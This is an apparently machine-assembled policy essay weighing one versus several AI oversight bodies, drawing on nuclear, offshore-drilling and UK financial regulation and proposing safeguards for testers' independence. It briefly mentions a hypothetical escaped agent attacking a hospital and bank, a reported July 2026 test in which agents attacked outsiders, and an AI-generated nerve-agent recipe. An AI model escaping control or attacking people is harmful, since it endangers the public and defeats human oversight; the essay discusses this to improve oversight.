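British regulators have uneven resources for overseeing AI. At the February hearing, Breeze said that Ofcom had around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. On that budget, the commission will struggle to hire even one good AI researcher, although its job includes dealing with discrimination by AI systems.

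A company also benefits from having one contact. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), written for the Irish debate, points out that firms dealing with several authorities may get inconsistent demands. Poland's draft law would also let a company ask the new authority for a binding opinion on how the rules apply to its product. Such an opinion would be much less useful if another regulator could later reach a different one.

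Speed matters most during an incident. If an escaped agent broke into a hospital in the morning and a bank in the afternoon, the health and financial regulators might each treat the attack as an isolated case, while a body that received both reports could connect them. Bill Gates made a broader version of this point in August 2026, when he called for national bodies that set AI priorities across government. Howse (2026) reported in *Gates’s call for AI coordination tests UK’s sector-led model* that he warned individual regulators might miss risks that span sectors. But Gates was asking for coordination, which doesn't require abolishing any regulator.

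A single oversight body also makes it clearer who is to blame when oversight fails. Lord Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argues that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". His criticism fits the case of an AI-generated recipe for a nerve agent, which no British regulator is clearly responsible for dealing with, though it is too harsh on Ofcom.

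### The case for several

People who know AI well may know little about the places where others use it. Stephenson gave the committee an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which used data to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it found, the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come back across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, which the data didn't show. An AI tester could have examined the software for weeks without thinking of that border. Stephenson wanted the government first to fund existing regulators properly, and to fund them to work together.

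Poland tried to answer this objection by giving the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms authorities seats on the new body's board. This should help in cases about banking or television. It helps less with medicine or policing, and a board member can't replace a department of hospital inspectors.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would be open to capture because it would create "a legal chokepoint" for lobbyists. The paper is concerned less with AI companies than with groups such as licensed professionals, who might want a law requiring one of their members to review an AI's work. With several regulators, a group that captured one would change the rules for only one field.

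Politicians can also capture an oversight body, and the number of bodies matters more in that case. A president who dislikes the findings of a single testing center only has to replace one director. Suppressing a result is much harder if a university, a standards agency and a foreign institute have all tested the same model. But small regulators can be easier for an industry to win over, because they often have only the industry to learn from.

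A second body may also catch the first one's mistakes. If two teams each miss one dangerous ability in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper about finance, describes a single central layer of regulation as a point of failure and recommends several independently designed layers.

In practice, different oversight bodies' mistakes are related. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Sharing it saves money and makes results comparable, but a flaw in the software could distort all their results at once. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the second team has written its own tests.

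Some campaigners want strong central rules and more than one enforcer. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set binding federal standards, require independent audits, and preserve states' right to go further. Companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, but a weak federal regulator could not lower the standard for the whole country.

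### Should the tester also be the regulator?

A government could have one testing body and still give the power to punish to another body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends this for Britain. It proposes giving the AI safety institute a basis in law and freedom from day-to-day political control, but no regulatory powers, because these would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The campaign group ControlAI instead proposes making the institute an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, also sees a weakness in a tester that can only advise developers.

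There is good evidence that people share less with someone who can punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator asked pilots to report their own mistakes, and many didn't trust it with the information. The following year NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports for the regulator and removing the names. The regulator agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. The system has since gathered more than two million reports.

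The evidence that companies can refuse a tester without powers is more recent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions in a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute. But it is doubtful that a power to fine would have changed this, because a company that has to choose between paying a British fine and displeasing its own government will probably pay the fine. The White House's request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Stan reported that an official told Politico that reviewing American models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

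Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines suggests when a combined body works. Britain's medicines regulator has its own laboratory, which tests batches of vaccine before they go on sale. Manufacturers may dislike dealing with a tester that can block their product, but they send samples because they can't sell a batch without a certificate. The same arrangement would work for AI only if a model needed approval before release and its developer badly wanted to sell it in that country.

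Without an approval rule, a division of labor looks better. A regulator could order a company to give the institute access, and the institute could do the testing and discuss any flaws with the company. The law could bar the regulator from fining the company for a flaw found this way unless the company hid it or failed to fix it by a deadline. This would encourage companies to be frank without letting them ignore the results.

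The Tony Blair Institute's plan to separate testers from regulators has a gap, because it would also have testers pass relevant information to regulators so that regulators can hold developers to account. A developer's lawyers would then treat talking to the tester much like talking to the regulator. The separation would protect trust only if the law set out which findings the tester could pass on and what the regulator could do with them.

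### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also decided whether reactors were safe. Hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of its own scientists doubted the reactors' emergency cooling systems and felt that managers had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. Congress also gave the new regulator a research office so that it could check the industry's claims itself.

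Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator, which had inherited much of its staff from the old agency. A valve had stuck open during the accident, as one had at an Ohio plant in 1977. The commission also found that people who had studied the Ohio event worried about a repeat, but their concerns never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

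The split removed a real conflict of interest and was probably worth making, but it didn't change how the staff thought or make anyone responsible for learning from near misses. Both lessons apply quite well to AI, because governments again want to spread a technology and judge its dangers at the same time. The British institute's place beside the AI Taskforce raises the same problem.

The comparison with nuclear regulation fails on control, because a reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and can't legally run without a license, while anyone can copy an open-weight model within hours without one. The Atomic Energy Commission also developed reactors itself, so its staff had more reason to defend them than government testers have to defend OpenAI's latest model.

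### The Minerals Management Service, 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. The revenue came to billions of dollars a year, so an inspector who delayed drilling also cost the government money. The agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Some staff were also too close to the companies. The department's inspector general found that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

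The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. Within a month, the interior secretary ordered the agency broken up. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it, one for leasing, one for revenue and one for safety. The change was fast because it did not require an act of Congress, but for the same reason a later secretary could reverse it.

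The presidential commission on the spill recommended going further, with a safety agency inside the department that had real independence and was led by a technical expert with a fixed term. The new safety bureau got neither the independence nor the fixed term. Giving safety its own organization in the breakup did not automatically improve its methods. In 2016 congressional auditors found that the bureau was still using some investigation policies from before the spill.

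AI institutes don't collect royalties, so the temptation is weaker for them. The inspectors failed even though they had legal powers that AI testers lack, including the right to board a rig and halt work. This suggests that legal powers are not enough on their own. The closest parallel is in staffing, since a small group of testers has to understand products designed by much larger and better-paid teams, which the testers often hope to join.

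### The Financial Services Authority, 2013

From 1997 the British government merged nine regulators into the Financial Services Authority, which became responsible both for the soundness of banks and for their treatment of customers. In September 2007 depositors queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a bank that had relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The authority admitted in its own review that it had supervised the bank badly. In a later report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, it described sustained political pressure for a "light touch".

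The authority also shared responsibility for handling a crisis with the Treasury and the Bank of England, but their written agreement didn't make clear who was in charge. Because of this second failure, the case counts against a loose partnership without a leader as well as a large merged body that neglected one of its jobs.

The UK Parliament abolished the Financial Services Authority, and two bodies replaced it in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority protects customers and markets. To settle some disputes in advance, Parliament let the Prudential Regulation Authority block actions by the Financial Conduct Authority that would threaten financial stability.

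British banks have been safer since, though much of the improvement came from tougher international rules on bank capital. But an independent review found that the conduct regulator had failed to supervise London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed in 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors. By 2025 ministers were moving back toward consolidation. They planned to merge the payments regulator into the conduct regulator after firms complained about having too many regulators.

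Banks report standard figures, such as how much capital they hold against losses, but AI companies have no standard figure for whether a model will obey its operators. The Financial Services Authority also had thousands of staff to divide, whereas splitting a testing team of 20 would leave two teams unable to do much.

All three governments separated conflicting goals, such as promoting reactors and judging their safety, but kept testing and enforcement together. The new nuclear regulator, the offshore safety bureau and both financial regulators can all examine a company and then punish it. The cases therefore support separating AI promotion from AI oversight, but offer little support for the claim that a tester must never have enforcement powers. People also remember these cases because the combined bodies failed. A fair comparison would include combined bodies that worked well enough that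 nobody broke them up.

### Applying this to the four forms

The table compares the forms of consolidation on the points that divide the two sides.

| Form | Scarce experts | Second opinion | Clear blame | How a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Stay in the same team | No change | Depends on the new reporting line | Move the body again |
| Federation | Stay with their employers | Survives if members may publish separately | Weak | Members stop cooperating |
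| Merger | Come together | Disappears unless outsiders can also test | Strong | Build new bodies |
| Legal centralization | May stay where they are | Others can test but not enforce | Strong | Pass another law |

Moving a safety institute within government changes little except whom its testers answer to, so the new host's other goals deserve the most attention. The nuclear and oil cases suggest that this host should not also have to promote the industry. Moving the institute closer to the head of government can still speed up warnings, but the American center's informal reporting to the White House shows that such access can come without clear responsibility.

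A federation keeps sector knowledge and is easy to start. Its likely weakness, as the Northern Rock crisis showed, is that members discover in an emergency that nobody has the authority to give orders. A government can reduce this risk with little effort by naming a lead for incidents in advance and rehearsing with the other members. It could also guarantee each member's right to publish a dissenting result, since members who share a name may otherwise feel pressure to agree.

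Merger suits bodies that do nearly the same work, especially in a small country where even the combined team would be modest. It is a poor way to combine an equality regulator with a body that tests AI for weapons risks, because the task that interests ministers most will probably crowd out the other. A merged body should have separate leaders and budgets for each main task, or it could neglect one of them, as the Financial Services Authority did.

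Centralized legal authority suits frontier models best. A model's ability to help a hacker is the same in every sector, so ten regulators testing it would mostly duplicate each other's work. The Digital Omnibus centralizes oversight when a model and product come from the same company, though a national authority may wait months for the central body to act. A better law would let a local regulator impose short emergency measures in the meantime.

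### Safeguards for an independent body

A promise to make an oversight body independent means little until it becomes law. The Tony Blair Institute says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body, became less effective because it never gained the independence it was supposed to have. Funding concerns can also weaken independence promised in law, as Poland's plans show. According to interface, a policy institute in Berlin, the digital ministry first wanted a fully independent agency, but the plan was scaled back after objections over cost. The February 2026 draft left the new authority's staff and budget inside the ministry whose policies the authority would have to check.

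Britain has a good model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts of the public finances. Like an AI safety institute, it can't order anyone to do anything. But the law gives it a right to government information and requires it to publish, and the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. An AI institute with the same protections could criticize a government AI project at much less risk to itself.

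A fixed term protects a director best if it outlasts an election and the law limits the grounds for dismissal, though even this protection is imperfect. American law allows a president to remove a nuclear safety commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds. Where courts won't enforce such limits, a duty to publish may protect the work better than a fixed term protects the director.

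That duty needs a deadline and a narrow exception. An institute could be required to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could give the full version to a committee of legislators with security clearance. If ministers blocked a report, the institute would have to announce that it was withholding one. Companies would dislike the deadline, but they would know about it before they shared a model.

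Companies could also put pressure on an oversight body through its funding. The Tony Blair Institute suggests exploring contributions from industry, which already pays for much financial and nuclear regulation. A levy set by law and paid by every large developer would avoid the problem with gifts and credits, which a company can withdraw. A waiting period before testers join a company they have examined would also help, though it shouldn't be so long that good researchers refuse to become testers.

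A separate investigator should examine serious incidents, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Congress made the board fully independent of the transportation department in 1975, so it can criticize the aviation regulator as well as the airline. The board can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. The transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

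AI oversight needs something similar, and the British institute's accident in July 2026 is the clearest reason. Its agents attacked outsiders during a test, and the institute itself then wrote the report on what had gone wrong. The report was unusually candid, but no public body should have to decide how candidly to describe its own mistakes. An investigator could start with a few permanent staff and borrow testers from an institute that had no part in the incident. It would also need the legal power to obtain a company's logs, because an agent's escape leaves no physical evidence for outsiders to inspect.
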